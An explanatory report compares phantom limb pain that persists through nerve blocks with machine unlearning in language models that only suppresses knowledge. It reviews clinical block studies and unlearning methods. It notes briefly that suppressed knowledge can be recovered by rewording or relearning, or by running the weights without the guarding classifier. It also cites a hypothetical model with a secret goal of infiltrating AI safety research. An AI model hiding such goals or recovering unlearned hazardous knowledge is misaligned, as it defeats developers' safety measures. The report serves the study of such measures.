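# Phantom pain after nerve block as a model for incomplete machine unlearning

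## Nerve blocks, phantom pain and machine unlearning: the terms of the comparison

Phantom limb pain is pain that a person feels in an amputated limb. In some patients, it continues even after a doctor numbs the nerves of the stump with a local anaesthetic. Machine unlearning means changing a trained AI model so that it no longer has some chosen knowledge or ability, while keeping the rest. After unlearning, a model may stop giving the unwanted answers although most of the computation behind them is still in place. Both cases raise the question of whether stopping a symptom or behaviour by blocking a pathway also removes its source.

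The French barber-surgeon Ambroise Paré described phantom pain in 1551, yet Wu, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *Pain without presence*, still find no consensus on its cause. Unlearning in large language models, the systems behind chatbots, is only a few years old, but researchers can copy a model, read every number inside it, and train a second one without the material to be unlearned. They can do none of this with a patient.

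### From nerve ending to brain

Pain from a foot starts at free nerve endings, the bare tips of sensory nerve cells, which respond to pressure, extreme temperature or chemicals from damaged tissue. StatPearls, an online medical reference, calls the processing of such signals nociception and uses "pain" for the resulting experience, which also depends on input from higher brain centres. So even in an intact body, the signal and the pain can each occur without the other.

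The signal travels up the nerve as electrical impulses. The nerve cell that carries it has its body in a dorsal root ganglion, a cluster of sensory cell bodies beside the spinal cord. For the leg, the relevant ganglia are in the lower back. A single fibre leaves the cell body and splits in two, with one branch running out to the foot and the other into the cord. There, a second nerve cell carries the signal across to the other side and up to the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain. A third carries it on to the somatosensory cortex, which holds a map of the body. Other routes reach the brainstem and areas involved in emotion, and fibres running back down from the brainstem can damp the signal in the cord.

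An amputation below the knee cuts the outer branch and removes its far end. The cell body in the ganglion, the inner branch and everything above them remain. The cut fibres sprout, and with nothing to reconnect to, they often grow into a neuroma, a tangle of nerve tissue that can fire without a stimulus. Pressing on a neuroma sometimes triggers pain in the phantom limb, but Satala, Onofrei and colleagues (2026), in *From Amputation to Persistent Pain*, judge the neuroma's role in phantom pain unclear and conclude that no single anatomical site explains the condition.

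Phantom pain is common. *The prevalence and risk factors for phantom limb pain in people with amputations* (Limakatso, Bedwell and colleagues, 2020) pooled 39 data sets covering 12,738 people and estimated that 64% of amputees have it, with a 95% confidence interval of 60 to 68%. That interval seems too narrow, because single studies ranged from under 30% to 85.6%, and nearly all of the variation reflected real differences between studies. Restricting the pool to the four studies with a low risk of bias gave a similar estimate, 63%, which is somewhat reassuring. A later telephone survey in two South African provinces, *The prevalence and risk factors for phantom limb pain*, found a prevalence of 72%.

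A nerve block stops signals at one point along a nerve. The doctor injects local anaesthetic beside the nerve, and the drug blocks the sodium channels that the fibres need to conduct impulses. The patient stays awake and can describe what the missing foot feels like. The effect lasts from 30 minutes to 12 hours or more, according to StatPearls' *Topical, Local, and Regional Anesthesia and Anesthetics*. When the drug clears, the fibres conduct as before.

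A doctor can therefore learn something from a block whether or not the pain stops. If the pain stops and returns as the drug wears off, impulses passing the blocked point were helping to sustain it, and their source survived the numbing. If the pain never stops, either something beyond the block sustains it or the block was incomplete. Vaso, Adahan and colleagues (2014), in *Peripheral nervous system origin of phantom limb pain*, note that phantom pain "frequently persists" through such blocks. *Reaffirming the link between chronic phantom limb pain and maintained missing hand representation* gives two reasons why this need not mean the pain comes from the brain: the thin C-fibres, which carry much of the pain signal, are hard to numb completely, and the dorsal root ganglion can fire by itself from a position the anaesthetic does not reach.

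### The parts of a language model

A language model takes in text and computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that this token comes next. A token is a word or a fragment of a word. The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, each of which recomputes them in the light of the surrounding text. The list at a given layer is the hidden state. After the last layer, the output layer converts the final hidden state into probabilities. Writing *h* for that final hidden state and *W* for the output layer's table of numbers:

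p(next token) = softmax(*W h*)

Softmax is a function that rescales a list of scores into positive numbers adding up to one.

The numbers in *W* and in all the layers are the model's weights. They typically start out random (Trott, *How a model got its weights*), and training adjusts them so that the model gets better at predicting tokens. Fine-tuning continues this training on a smaller, chosen body of text, and many unlearning methods are fine-tuning with an unusual objective.

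A neural network generally doesn't store a fact in a single place in its weights. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) compares these networks to brains: when part of either is damaged, performance tends to decline gradually because the information is spread out. This makes it hard to remove one item cleanly and to confirm that the removal has worked.

Suppose an engineer wants a model to stop answering the question "What house was Draco Malfoy in?" and edits only *W*, so that the first token of the right answer always gets a very low score. The model will now say something else. But no weight before the output layer has changed, so the final hidden state *h* for that question is exactly the same as before, and anyone who could read the answer out of *h* before the edit still can. This edit is the closest thing in a network to a nerve block. Actual unlearning methods act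 at different depths, some on the input, some on the hidden states and some on the output.

### Forgetting, and what to measure it against

Developers want unlearning for several unrelated reasons. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, mention privacy regulation and the correction of outdated or harmful content. European data protection law gives people a right to have personal data erased, and a model may have memorised some of it. Copyright holders may object to a model that reproduces their books. In all these cases a developer could in principle delete the text and retrain the model from scratch, but that costs about as much as the original training.

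Safety researchers have a further motive, and it depends the most on the knowledge being gone. A developer who can show that a model lacks the knowledge needed for some catastrophe does not have to show that the model would refuse to help. A post on the forum LessWrong, *bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning*, gives the example of a model with a secret goal of infiltrating AI safety research. If the model does not know where the relevant discussions happen or what a test environment looks like, it can do less damage. The argument fails if the knowledge is still there and a clever prompt can bring it out.

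The standard set-up divides the data into a forget set, whose influence the developer wants to remove, and a retain set, whose influence should stay. The ideal result is the retain-only model, which researchers train without the forget set. Papers also call it the gold model or the retrained model. Unlearning is meant to avoid the computation needed to train this model, so the model serves more as a yardstick in experiments than as a practical option.

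The retrained model is a necessary baseline because a model that has never seen a text can still answer questions about it. *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (2026) includes a benchmark built on news articles, on which the original model scored 57.9 for reproducing the articles word for word and 64.4 for answering questions about their content. The model retrained without the articles still scored 20.2 and 31.7, presumably because some of the content is guessable and some appears elsewhere. Gradient ascent, which trains a model to make the forget set less likely, brought both scores to zero and would have ranked first if zero were the target. But it also wrecked the model, bringing its score on the retained material to zero.

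The retain-only model's abilities also depend on what the developer is trying to remove. A stored fact is a single association, like the one between Draco Malfoy and his school house, and a model trained without the forget set mostly has to guess it. A capability is the ability to do a whole class of tasks, such as finding security holes in software. It draws on general skills, like reading code and planning, that a model also learns from the retain set. A model trained without any hacking manuals would therefore still have some of the capability, and might work out more of it by reasoning. Removing all of it would mean removing general skills the developer wanted to keep.

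In this report, suppression means that the model no longer expresses the knowledge, whether or not it still holds it. Erasure means that nobody can read the knowledge from the model, or restore it, more easily than with a retain-only model. A tester can check for suppression by asking the model questions. However many questions go unanswered, they can't establish erasure, because it depends on what is inside the network and what the network would do after further training.

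The literature draws the same distinction under various names. The survey *SoK* (2025) sorts methods by whether they aim to remove knowledge or only to suppress its effects on behaviour. Mahmood, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026), in *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures*, distinguish erasure from obfuscation and measure surface leakage separately from traces in the hidden states. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) tests for reversibility by comparing a model's score on the forget-related task before unlearning, after unlearning, and after brief relearning. If the score falls steeply and then returns to its original level, the forgetting was reversible. This evidence is useful but incomplete without a retain-only model for comparison, since that model would also learn something from the same relearning. Only the difference between the two models counts against erasure. Hsu,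 Niroula and colleagues (2025), in *The Unseen Threat*, include this comparison in their definition of residual knowledge, which an unlearned model has when it still recognises slightly altered forget samples that a retrained model gets wrong.

Deliberately cutting a pathway on both sides may not remove every trace of a concept either. *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations* (2025) describes networks trained so that a chosen concept occupies a known dimension of the hidden state. To remove the concept, the researchers either set the weights that write to and read from that dimension to zero or delete the dimension. The concept then contributes nothing to the output through that dimension, but the researchers expect it to have left a lasting and possibly detectable imprint on the others. Because it is hard to tell whether knowledge has persisted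 in large models, Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) used two-layer networks in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, which are small enough to inspect directly what the weights encode.

### An analogy and its neighbours

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of machine unlearning with phantom pain or nerve blocks. The comparison is an analogy, with no theory or body of results to support it.

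Similar comparisons do exist. Shah, Hu and Le (2025), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, start from the film *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, in which a clinic erases a relationship from a man's memory and pieces of it keep resurfacing. They predict that if unlearning only suppresses the output, facts with many connections to other facts should still be the ones that leak. After a method that overwrites answers with generic text, the correlation between connectedness and recall stayed positive, at 0.16 to 0.33. After a method based on gradient ascent it turned negative, and they infer that this method damaged the underlying knowledge. The sign change is striking, but the correlations are modest. They are also based on what the models wrote, so any conclusion about what happened inside the models is an inference.

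To support an unlearning method, *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) draws a parallel with experiments in which people repeatedly stop themselves from recalling a memory and later find it harder to recall. But those experiments show a decline in access to the memory, which is suppression by the definitions above. *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (2024) borrows the term "neuroplasticity" to describe how a concept reappears in other neurons after researchers prune the ones that carried it and retrain the model.

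Neural networks have been linked to phantom limbs before, but in the opposite direction. "A neural network model of phantom limbs", a 1995 paper by Spitzer and colleagues included in a reading list from the International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP), uses the network as a model of the patient. *lex-cognitive-phantom*, an archived software package in the Ruby Toolbox catalogue, gives AI agents a fading "phantom" for each tool or permission they lose. In that package the removal corresponds to the amputation, whereas in the comparison below it corresponds to the anaesthetic and the amputation has no counterpart.

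| In the patient | In the language model | What would have to hold for the pair to be any use |
|---|---|---|
| Nerve between stump and spinal cord | Input or output interface | The interface carries the knowledge without being where the model holds it |
| Nerve block | Unlearning step | The step changes what gets through and leaves the rest of the network much as it was |
| Source of the pain | Internal circuitry that produces the knowledge or capability | Researchers can find it, and show that behaviour depends on it |
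| Persisting pain | Recovered capability | The capability was there all along, and the test did not teach it afresh |

Each row is a proposal to test. The second looks the weakest, because an anaesthetic wears off and doesn't change how nerves are connected, whereas unlearning usually changes weights permanently and might in some cases destroy the source. The fourth row combines two cases that a clinician would separate. A model that produces the answer when a tester rewords the question resembles a patient whose pain continues during the block. A model that produces it only after further training is closer to a patient whose pain returns after the block, although training adds something to the model and an anaesthetic wearing off adds nothing to the nerve.

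The third row has the same limit as the clinical evidence. Pain that outlasts a complete nerve block shows only that something beyond the injection site sustains it, which could be the ganglion, the spinal cord or the brain. Likewise, when an answer survives an edit to the output layer, its source could lie in any earlier layer.

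## What nerve blocks reveal about the source of phantom pain

*Effects of regional anesthesia on phantom limb pain* (Birbaumer et al., 1997) was an early attempt to locate the source of phantom pain that outlasts a nerve block. The researchers injected local anaesthetic around the brachial plexus, the bundle of nerves that serves the arm, in ten people who had lost all or part of an arm. Six had phantom pain before the block. It almost vanished in three of them, falling by an average of 3.8 points on an 11-point scale, and continued in the other three. They also recorded the brain's electrical activity to see how the somatosensory cortex mapped the body during the block. The map shifted in the three people whose pain had almost vanished, but not in the three still in pain or the four who had no phantom pain before the block.

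This pattern fitted a theory that several of the same researchers had proposed two years earlier. In the somatosensory cortex, the hand's area lies between the areas for the face and the upper arm. Taub, Uswatte and Mark (2014), in *The functional significance of cortical reorganization and the parallel development of CI therapy*, describe monkey experiments suggesting that these borders can move. Twelve years after surgeons cut the sensory nerve roots serving a monkey's arm, touching its face activated the whole of the former arm area, 10 to 14 millimetres of cortex. Flor, Elbert and colleagues (1995), in *Phantom-limb pain as a perceptual correlate of cortical reorganization following arm amputation*, looked for the same shift in people by touching amputees' lips and locating the response in the brain. Amputees with larger shifts had worse phantom pain, with a correlation of 0.93. The study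 had only 13 participants, and a correlation that high is probably an overestimate. The finding led to the maladaptive plasticity theory, according to which the deprived hand area starts to respond to input from neighbouring body parts, and the person feels the result as pain in the missing hand.

The 1997 results fit this theory, but they fit equally well with the idea that firing in the cut nerves drives both the pain and the shift in the map. Where the map stayed shifted, the pain persisted even though the anaesthetic had numbed the arm's nerves, so the shifted map seemed to be sustaining the pain. But if firing in the cut nerves could be driving both, a block that stopped the firing would remove both, while one that let some of it through, or lay on the wrong side of a firing ganglion, would remove neither. The map also moved within the few hours that a block lasts, which counts against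 a fixed rewiring of the cortex, because whatever had changed there still depended on signals from the arm's nerves. And with three people in each group, a couple of badly placed injections could have produced the whole contrast.

### Blocks at the spine and the ganglion

An injection at the brachial plexus can't show which of these interpretations is correct, because the ganglia lie between the injection site and the spinal cord. Vaso and colleagues therefore injected closer to the spinal cord. They treated 31 people who had lost all or part of a leg, 16 in Tirana and 15 near Tel Aviv.

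Eleven of the Tirana patients had a spinal block, in which a doctor injects lidocaine, a local anaesthetic, into the fluid around the nerve roots in the lower back. This stops signals from both legs, including any that start in the ganglia. Phantom pain had averaged 7.1 out of 10 before the block. It disappeared in all eleven patients, usually within five to ten minutes, and began to return after two or three hours, at about the time they could move their legs again.

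Thirteen of the Tirana patients had an injection at the ganglion itself, and eight of them also had the spinal block on another day. The doctors used a CT scanner to guide the needle into the gap between two vertebrae where the ganglion sits. The pain disappeared in eleven of the thirteen and fell by an estimated 60% and 90% in the other two. One man had lost both legs and had phantom pain on both sides. An injection on the right stopped the pain on only that side, and an injection on the left a week later did the same on the left. This is good evidence that the drug was acting locally. If it had worked through the bloodstream, or by spreading up to the spinal cord, each injection should have relieved the pain on both sides.

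One of the thirteen was a 57-year-old man from Kosovo who had stepped on a land mine eleven years earlier. He felt his missing big toe as tightly bound, with pain of 5 to 6 out of 10, and his other missing toes as present but painless. With the needle in place, the doctors told him they were about to inject something but injected nothing. He felt no change. Then, without telling him, they injected salt water and a contrast dye, again with no effect. Five minutes later they injected lidocaine, also without telling him, and within two minutes he volunteered that only one edge of the toe still felt bound. He continued to feel the painless toes until a second injection, at the next ganglion up.

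The other Tirana patients went through similar controls at the ganglion. Sometimes the doctors announced a pain-relieving injection and gave none. Almost nobody reported a change after these sham injections or after injections of salt water, and phantom pain never stopped before the lidocaine was injected. Expectation alone is therefore unlikely to explain the relief. Vaso and colleagues acknowledge that the study still falls short of a proper trial, because no group received only placebo and the medical staff knew what they were injecting. The researchers did not follow patients systematically after the first few hours. Patients also received a steroid with the lidocaine, so relief that outlasted the anaesthetic can't be attributed to it alone.

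These results place the source of the pain at or before the ganglion, but full-strength lidocaine at the ganglion stops both impulses that start there and impulses passing through from the stump. To separate the two, the doctors near Tel Aviv used a dilute solution. It takes a concentration of roughly 100 millimolar to stop an impulse already travelling along a nerve, but only about 10 micromolar, ten thousand times less, to stop ganglion cells from starting one. A weak enough solution should therefore stop the ganglion's own impulses and let signals from the stump through. Ten of the fifteen patients reported complete relief, four reported a reduction of 75 to 95%, and one estimated that the pain had halved. Their stumps did not go numb, and they could walk on their artificial legs moments later. Vaso and colleagues concluded that the ganglion is the main generator of phantom pain.

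This last step is weaker than the rest. The solution was 0.3% lidocaine, about a seventh of the strength that blocks a nerve and more than a thousand times the strength that quiets a ganglion. The claim that it let the stump's signals through therefore rests on the patients' ability to feel and walk. Both abilities depend largely on thick nerve fibres, so the thin pain fibres could have stopped conducting undetected. The patients near Tel Aviv also received the lidocaine, dye and steroid mixed together, without the separate control injections that make the Tirana results persuasive.

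Vaso and colleagues also gave two of the Tirana patients an ordinary nerve block in the leg, with 2% lidocaine. Neither patient's background pain changed, although blocks nearer the spine had removed or reduced it in both. This comparison is the most important one for the ganglion theory, but it is weak evidence. A leg has two main nerves, the femoral at the front and the sciatic at the back, and the doctors seem to have blocked only one in each patient. Signals from the stump could have travelled up the other. One of the two men felt pain in the outer edge of the foot, which the lowest ganglia mostly serve, yet the ganglion injection that relieved him was two levels higher. The drug presumably spread, and Vaso and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out spread between neighbouring ganglia.

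Foell, Flor and colleagues (2014) objected in a letter to the same journal, *Peripheral origin of phantom limb pain: is it all resolved?*. Martin Diers, who co-wrote the letter, explained why in IASP's *Phantom limb pain: peripheral or central origin?*. Every amputee loses the normal input from the limb, but only some develop phantom pain. Earlier work had found that the cut nerves also keep sending spontaneous signals in amputees without phantom pain, so abnormal firing alone can't explain why some phantoms hurt and others don't. Diers and his co-authors still suggested that noisy firing in damaged pain fibres might cause both the pain and the changes in the brain. Devor, Vaso and colleagues (2014) replied in the same issue with *PNS origin of phantom limb sensation and pain*.

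The objection seems right about what a successful block can establish. The relief in Tirana shows that those patients' phantom pain needed input from the peripheral nerves. No block can show whether a brain without maladaptive changes would have turned the same input into pain. Similarly, unplugging a microphone silences a howling loudspeaker whether the fault was noise in the microphone or an amplifier turned up too high.

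### How often an ordinary nerve block works

The largest trial is evidence against the ganglion being the main generator of phantom pain in most people. If it were, a block further out along the nerve should usually fail. *Ambulatory continuous peripheral nerve blocks to treat postamputation phantom limb pain* (Ilfeld, Khatibi and colleagues, 2021) enrolled 144 people with established phantom pain after losing part of an arm or leg. Doctors placed one thin tube beside the brachial plexus for an arm, or two for a leg, beside the femoral and sciatic nerves. They first injected lidocaine through the tubes to check their position. Twenty minutes later, median phantom pain had fallen from 5 out of 10 to 0.

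Everyone in the trial knew they were getting this first injection, so part of the drop could be a placebo effect. The next stage controlled for this. For six days a portable pump delivered either ropivacaine, a longer-acting anaesthetic, or salt water, and neither the patients nor the staff knew which. The day after the pumps started, the median pain score was 0 with ropivacaine and 3.3 with salt water (Ilfeld, Khatibi and colleagues, 2021, *Immediate Effects of a Continuous Peripheral Nerve Block*). This difference may understate ropivacaine's effect, because patients rated their pain over the whole period since the tubes went in, and for the first several hours the lidocaine was still working in both groups.

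*Peripheral mechanisms in postamputation pain* (Buch, 2019), a doctoral thesis at Aarhus University, reports an effect in the same direction from a smaller placebo-controlled crossover study. The same people received lidocaine and salt water on separate occasions, and their phantom pain fell more after the lidocaine. The thesis also found that neuromas were common among amputees, but no more common in those with pain than in those without, which supports Diers's point about amputees without pain.

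So a nerve block relieves phantom pain in many patients, probably most, but pain persists through a good block in a sizeable minority. In the large trial, about a quarter of the treated patients had pain scores of at least 2 when measured twenty minutes after the lidocaine, and about a quarter had scores of at least 2.5 a day into the ropivacaine infusion. In the 1997 experiment, pain persisted in three of the six patients.

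This is hard to reconcile with the ganglion being the main source of pain in everyone, because the tubes lay well outside the spine, where an anaesthetic should leave a firing ganglion alone. The main source may be the ganglion in some patients and the stump in others. Satala and colleagues think that the contributions of nerves, spinal cord and brain vary between people and over time. Alternatively, several sources may add up. Vaso and colleagues suggest that pain may become noticeable only when the combined firing of several ganglia crosses a threshold, which would explain why numbing one ganglion was usually enough. If firing from the stump counts towards the same total, a nerve block could bring that total below the threshold while the ganglia are still active.

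Four weeks after the infusion began, and about three weeks after it ended, average phantom pain was 3.0 in the ropivacaine group and 4.5 in the placebo group. After adjustment for baseline differences, the gap was 1.3 points (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 2.2). A drop of about 1.7 points is usually large enough to matter to a single patient, so the average benefit was modest, though some patients may have benefited much more. Ilfeld and colleagues found few differences between the groups in the weeks just after the infusion, then a clear one again at day 28. A real treatment effect would be expected to fade steadily, so the four-week result needs replication.

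After four weeks, patients could choose to have the other treatment, and 65 did. Later comparisons cover only those who declined it, which is a biased sample. Their pain at six months was down by a median of 3.0 points after ropivacaine and 1.5 after salt water. At twelve months the figures were 2.5 and 2.0, so little benefit over salt water remained. If the longer effect is real, interrupting the signal for six days caused a change in the nerve, spinal cord or brain that lasted for weeks. Ilfeld and colleagues had hoped for this, on the theory that blocking the signal for long enough would let the cortex reorganise, but they did not scan anyone's brain. They conclude that abnormal input from the nerves often maintains phantom pain, and they leave the exact cause open.

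### The brain's map of a missing hand

The maladaptive plasticity theory depends on the map in the cortex changing after an amputation. Until recently, nobody had checked this in the same people before and after losing a limb. Researchers had compared amputees with people who had both hands, or an amputee's two hemispheres with each other. In *Stable cortical body maps before and after arm amputation*, Schone, Maimon-Mor and colleagues (2025) spent seven years recruiting people who were about to lose an arm, and completed the study with three. Each had two scans before surgery and further scans three and six months after it. One had another scan at a year and a half, and another at five years. Sixteen people with intact arms had scans over the first six months for comparison.

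In the scanner, the participants tapped one finger at a time, pursed their lips or flexed their toes. After surgery they tried to move the fingers of the phantom hand, which all three could feel. Unlike imagining the movement, trying to move a phantom finger contracts the muscles in the stump, and the brain activity differs too. The map of the hand hardly changed. For each finger, the detailed pattern of activity before surgery was compared with the pattern six months after, and the correlations ranged from 0.68 to 0.91. A classifier trained on scans from before the amputation could still tell the phantom fingers apart at the last scan, with an accuracy of about 90% in two participants and 67% in the one scanned at five years. The area for the lips did not expand into the hand's area. In two of the three participants, the finger patterns were somewhat less distinct at the end than at the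 start, which may only reflect the long gap between scans.

Three people is a small sample, but the result agrees with earlier scans of long-term amputees. *Revealing the neural fingerprints of a missing hand* (Kikkert, Kolasinski and colleagues, 2016) found separate areas for the individual fingers of a missing hand decades after the amputation. Schone and colleagues also explain how the monkey experiments could have given a false impression. The experimenters touched one body part after another and assigned each patch of cortex to the part that produced the strongest response. They couldn't touch a missing finger, so they always assigned its patch to a neighbouring body part, even if that part's response was weak and had existed before the finger was lost.

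*Adult human cortex does not reorganize after amputation* (Askham, 2025), a news article, reports three objections from the neuroscientist Ben Godde, who defends reorganisation. First, the monkey maps came from touch, whereas attempted movement activates the cortex through commands from the brain's own motor areas, so a map drawn from movement could stay stable while a map drawn from touch changed. Second, Godde argues that when a weak response to a neighbouring finger emerges after an amputation, this is itself a functional reorganisation, whatever the wiring. Third, all three participants had diseased or damaged arms, so their maps might have changed before the first scan. Tamar Makin, who led the study, answers the first objection by pointing out that moving the lips also stimulates touch receptors in them, and the lips' area did not move. Her answer does not cover the missing hand, which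 nobody can touch. On the third objection, the hand's map looked normal before surgery, which makes a large earlier change unlikely.

Other evidence supports some remapping. *Reassessing cortical reorganization in the primary sensorimotor cortex following arm amputation*, a study that Makin also worked on, found that the lips' area in amputees was on average 7.8 millimetres closer to the hand area than on the other side of the brain. On IASP's website Makin has argued that such a shift shows only that the centre of the lips' area has moved towards the hand's territory, not that the lips have taken it over. In 2026 an exploratory study, *Ipsilateral inhibitory rTMS restores interhemispheric motor cortex balance and reduces phantom limb pain*, treated two amputees with magnetic pulses to the brain. Before treatment, the motor area for the remaining part of the limb was enlarged on the affected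 side. After treatment, this asymmetry shrank and the pain fell. The researchers consider this closest to the older theory, but add that their design can't decide between it and the view that the hand's map persists. With two patients, the study also can't show which change caused the other.

Kikkert and three colleagues scanned 27 arm amputees for *Reaffirming the link between chronic phantom limb pain and maintained missing hand representation* (2018). Those with worse chronic phantom pain had stronger activity in the missing hand's brain area when they moved the phantom hand. The correlation was 0.49, and 0.54 among the 16 who had not taken part in the group's earlier study. Under the maladaptive plasticity theory, the hand's representation should instead be weaker in people with more pain. The lips' area had also not spread into the hand's. Kikkert and colleagues suspect that continuing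 input from the cut nerves sustains both the activity in the hand's area and the pain.

The two correlations may not conflict. Diers points out that the 1995 study measured the response to touching the lip, while the later studies measured the response to moving the phantom hand. In a computer simulation by another group, a scenario with strong phantom pain produced both more reorganisation and more activity during phantom movement. The two can therefore occur together, though the simulation doesn't show that they do in patients.

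The preserved map seems to determine where a person feels phantom pain, such as in a particular toe or finger, but something has to drive the map before the person feels any pain. Everyone with two healthy hands has such a map and no phantom pain. On average, the amputees in the 2018 study activated the missing hand's area about as much as people with intact hands did. Vaso and colleagues also cite evidence that direct electrical stimulation of the somatosensory cortex does not hurt. Similarly, if a trace of the forgotten material remains in a language model's hidden states after unlearning, that trace need not be what produces an answer.

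Losing input from a limb doesn't usually make it hurt either, at least within hours. In *Exploring phantom phenomena following brachial plexus block in intact limbs*, Pettersen, Valle and colleagues (2025) questioned 14 people who had a brachial plexus block for hand or arm surgery. Thirteen felt a phantom arm, often in a different position from the real one. Only one had phantom pain, a stabbing in the thumb that lasted ten minutes and reached 4 out of 10. So the brain can apparently generate a painless phantom without input from the arm, which counts against the claim by Vaso and colleagues that peripheral firing drives both painless and painful phantoms. But the rarity of pain also means that lost input alone does not explain it. These people had no cut nerves, and the block was too short to show the effects of changes that take months to develop.

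### Four explanations for pain that outlasts a block

Suppose a woman has lost a leg below the knee, and her phantom foot still hurts after a doctor injects anaesthetic beside the sciatic nerve. There are four possible explanations. The block may be incomplete, so that some impulses from the stump still get past the drug. The signals may start in a ganglion, which is part of the peripheral nervous system but lies nearer the brain than the injection. They may be taking another route that the drug didn't reach. Finally, the spinal cord or brain may be sustaining the pain without any input from the leg.

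All four look the same to the patient, but they differ in what should happen if the doctor blocks somewhere else.

| Explanation | Stronger block of the same nerve | Dilute anaesthetic at the ganglion | Full-strength anaesthetic at the ganglion | Spinal block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete block | Pain stops | Pain continues | Pain stops | Pain stops |
| Ganglion firing by itself | Pain continues | Pain stops | Pain stops | Pain stops |
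| Parallel route | Pain continues | Pain continues | Pain continues, unless the route runs through that ganglion | Pain stops, unless the route enters above the block |
| Spinal cord or brain alone | Pain continues | Pain continues | Pain continues | Pain continues |

The predictions hold only if the anaesthetic reaches its target and stays there, so doctors check each block for numbness in the skin that the nerve serves and weakness in its muscles. After the spinal blocks in Tirana, both legs were numb and weak. In the large trial, doctors confirmed that each patient had lost feeling in the right places before assigning them to a pump. A third check is to tap the stump over a neuroma, which normally causes a jolt of pain in the stump or the phantom. If the tap no longer hurts, signals from that neuroma are not getting through. This tests the pain pathway more directly than numbness does,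 but it hurts when the block has failed, so Vaso and colleagues used it sparingly.

None of the checks is conclusive. One woman's phantom pain disappeared after a spinal block, although tapping the stump still hurt and she could still feel the phantom legs, so the block was probably incomplete but still enough to stop the phantom pain. In the man with the femoral nerve block, tapping no longer caused phantom pain, but the background pain continued. An incomplete block is unlikely to explain this, which leaves the ganglion, the unblocked sciatic nerve, or the spinal cord and brain as possible sources. A block nearer the spine relieved his pain, so the cord or brain was unlikely to be sustaining it alone. This relief doesn't show whether the pain came from the ganglion or the sciatic nerve, because full-strength anaesthetic near the spine can stop signals from both. To tell them apart, the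 doctor would have had to block both nerves in the leg first, and then try the dilute solution at the ganglion.

Parallel routes are easy to overlook because they need not run through the limb. *Referred cramping phantom hand pain* (Dietrich, Nehrdich and colleagues, 2018) describes a person who had lost a forearm and had constant pain in the phantom hand. Touching the person's face set off a painful cramp in the phantom. During a block of the brachial plexus, both the constant pain and the cramp disappeared. But according to a summary of the case, Medznat's *Axillary blockade of the brachial plexus found to resolve phantom limb cramp*, a touch on the face still felt like a touch on the phantom hand. Nerves from the face enter the brain directly, so no injection in the arm could have stopped that sensation. In this case the route from the face carried touch, but the pain also depended on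 the arm's nerves. In other patients a route like this could conceivably carry pain, and then even a perfect block of the limb would not stop it.

Phantom pain that continued through a complete spinal block would be the clearest evidence that the pain can come from the spinal cord or brain. None of the eleven patients in Tirana had this. Vaso and colleagues mention rare reports of people whose phantom pain had stopped long before but returned temporarily after a spinal anaesthetic. They suspect that the injection irritated the ganglia or the cord, for instance because the fluid was cold. That is plausible but untested, and the reports would also fit the idea that the central nervous system can sometimes produce the pain on its own. Even a clear case of pain continuing through a complete block would not show whether the cord or the brain produced it. The injection goes in more than 12 centimetres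 below the part of the cord that serves the legs, so it cuts the cord off from the legs but leaves the cord itself working.

Relief is harder to interpret than the table suggests. A spinal cord or brain that has become oversensitive, but still needs some input to produce pain, would stop producing it after a successful block at any level. Blocks alone could not distinguish this patient from one with a normal brain and a very active ganglion. They can find the point beyond which the pain no longer needs input, but they cannot reveal an abnormality further up that still depends on that input.

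Nobody seems to have taken a group of patients through the whole sequence. Buch recommends similar blinded, randomised crossover trials, with blocks at different levels, to find out how much the injured nerve, the ganglion and the spinal canal each contribute to each patient's pain.

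## How unlearning methods work and which part of the network they change

Some unlearning methods change only a model's inputs or outputs and leave its weights as they were. These methods can only suppress knowledge, because the original network is unchanged. Other methods retrain the whole network or a few of its middle layers, and it is harder to tell whether they remove knowledge or only suppress it.

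### Changing the input or the answer

The methods that take the least compute add text to the user's prompt. *SoK* describes in-context unlearning, in which the developer puts worked examples before the user's question, some with wrong answers about the forget set and others with right answers about everything else. Another method keeps the forget set in a searchable store. If a question matches something in the store, the software adds an instruction to keep that material confidential.

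Embedding-corrupted prompts act slightly later. An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token as it enters the first layer. A small classifier checks whether a prompt concerns the forget set, and if it does, the software distorts the prompt's embeddings before the network processes them. Developers tune the distortion in advance so the model's answers resemble those of a retain-only model.

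These methods do little harm to the model's other abilities. But a prompt that the classifier misses reaches the original model, and anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the classifier.

A developer can also adjust the scores that the network gives to each possible next token. One way is to train a second model to predict the forget set but not the retain set, and subtract its scores from the main model's. Tokens with high scores in the second model lose much of their score, while the others barely change. This resembles the output-layer edit in the Draco Malfoy example, because the main model's final hidden state does not change.

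Refusal training changes the weights by fine-tuning the model on questions from the forget set, paired with refusals or plausible false answers. *TOFU* (2024) includes a list of suitable refusals, such as "I don't have that information." A variant called direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model to make a preferred answer to each question more likely relative to a rejected one. For unlearning, the refusal is the preferred answer and the truth is the rejected one. The training can alter weights anywhere in the network, but its objective covers only the model's output. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, found that models trained in these ways also tended to say they didn't know the answers to common-knowledge questions.

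### Training the weights against the forget set

Ordinary training makes a text more probable. Gradient ascent makes the forget set less probable, in the hope that running the training backwards will undo it. Because gradient ascent alone quickly wrecks a model, developers usually add a term for the retain set. The resulting method is gradient difference, or GradDiff, and training minimises this loss:

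*L*(GradDiff) = mean over *F* of log *p*(*y* | *x*) − λ × mean over *R* of log *p*(*y* | *x*)

*F* is the forget set and *R* the retain set. Each item pairs a prompt *x* with the text *y* that should follow it, and *p*(*y* | *x*) is the probability the model currently gives to *y* after *x*. λ sets how much the retain set counts. Lowering the first term reduces the probability of the forget answers, and lowering the second raises the probability of the retained ones. In a common variant, the second term instead penalises the model for departing from the original model's probabilities on the retain set.

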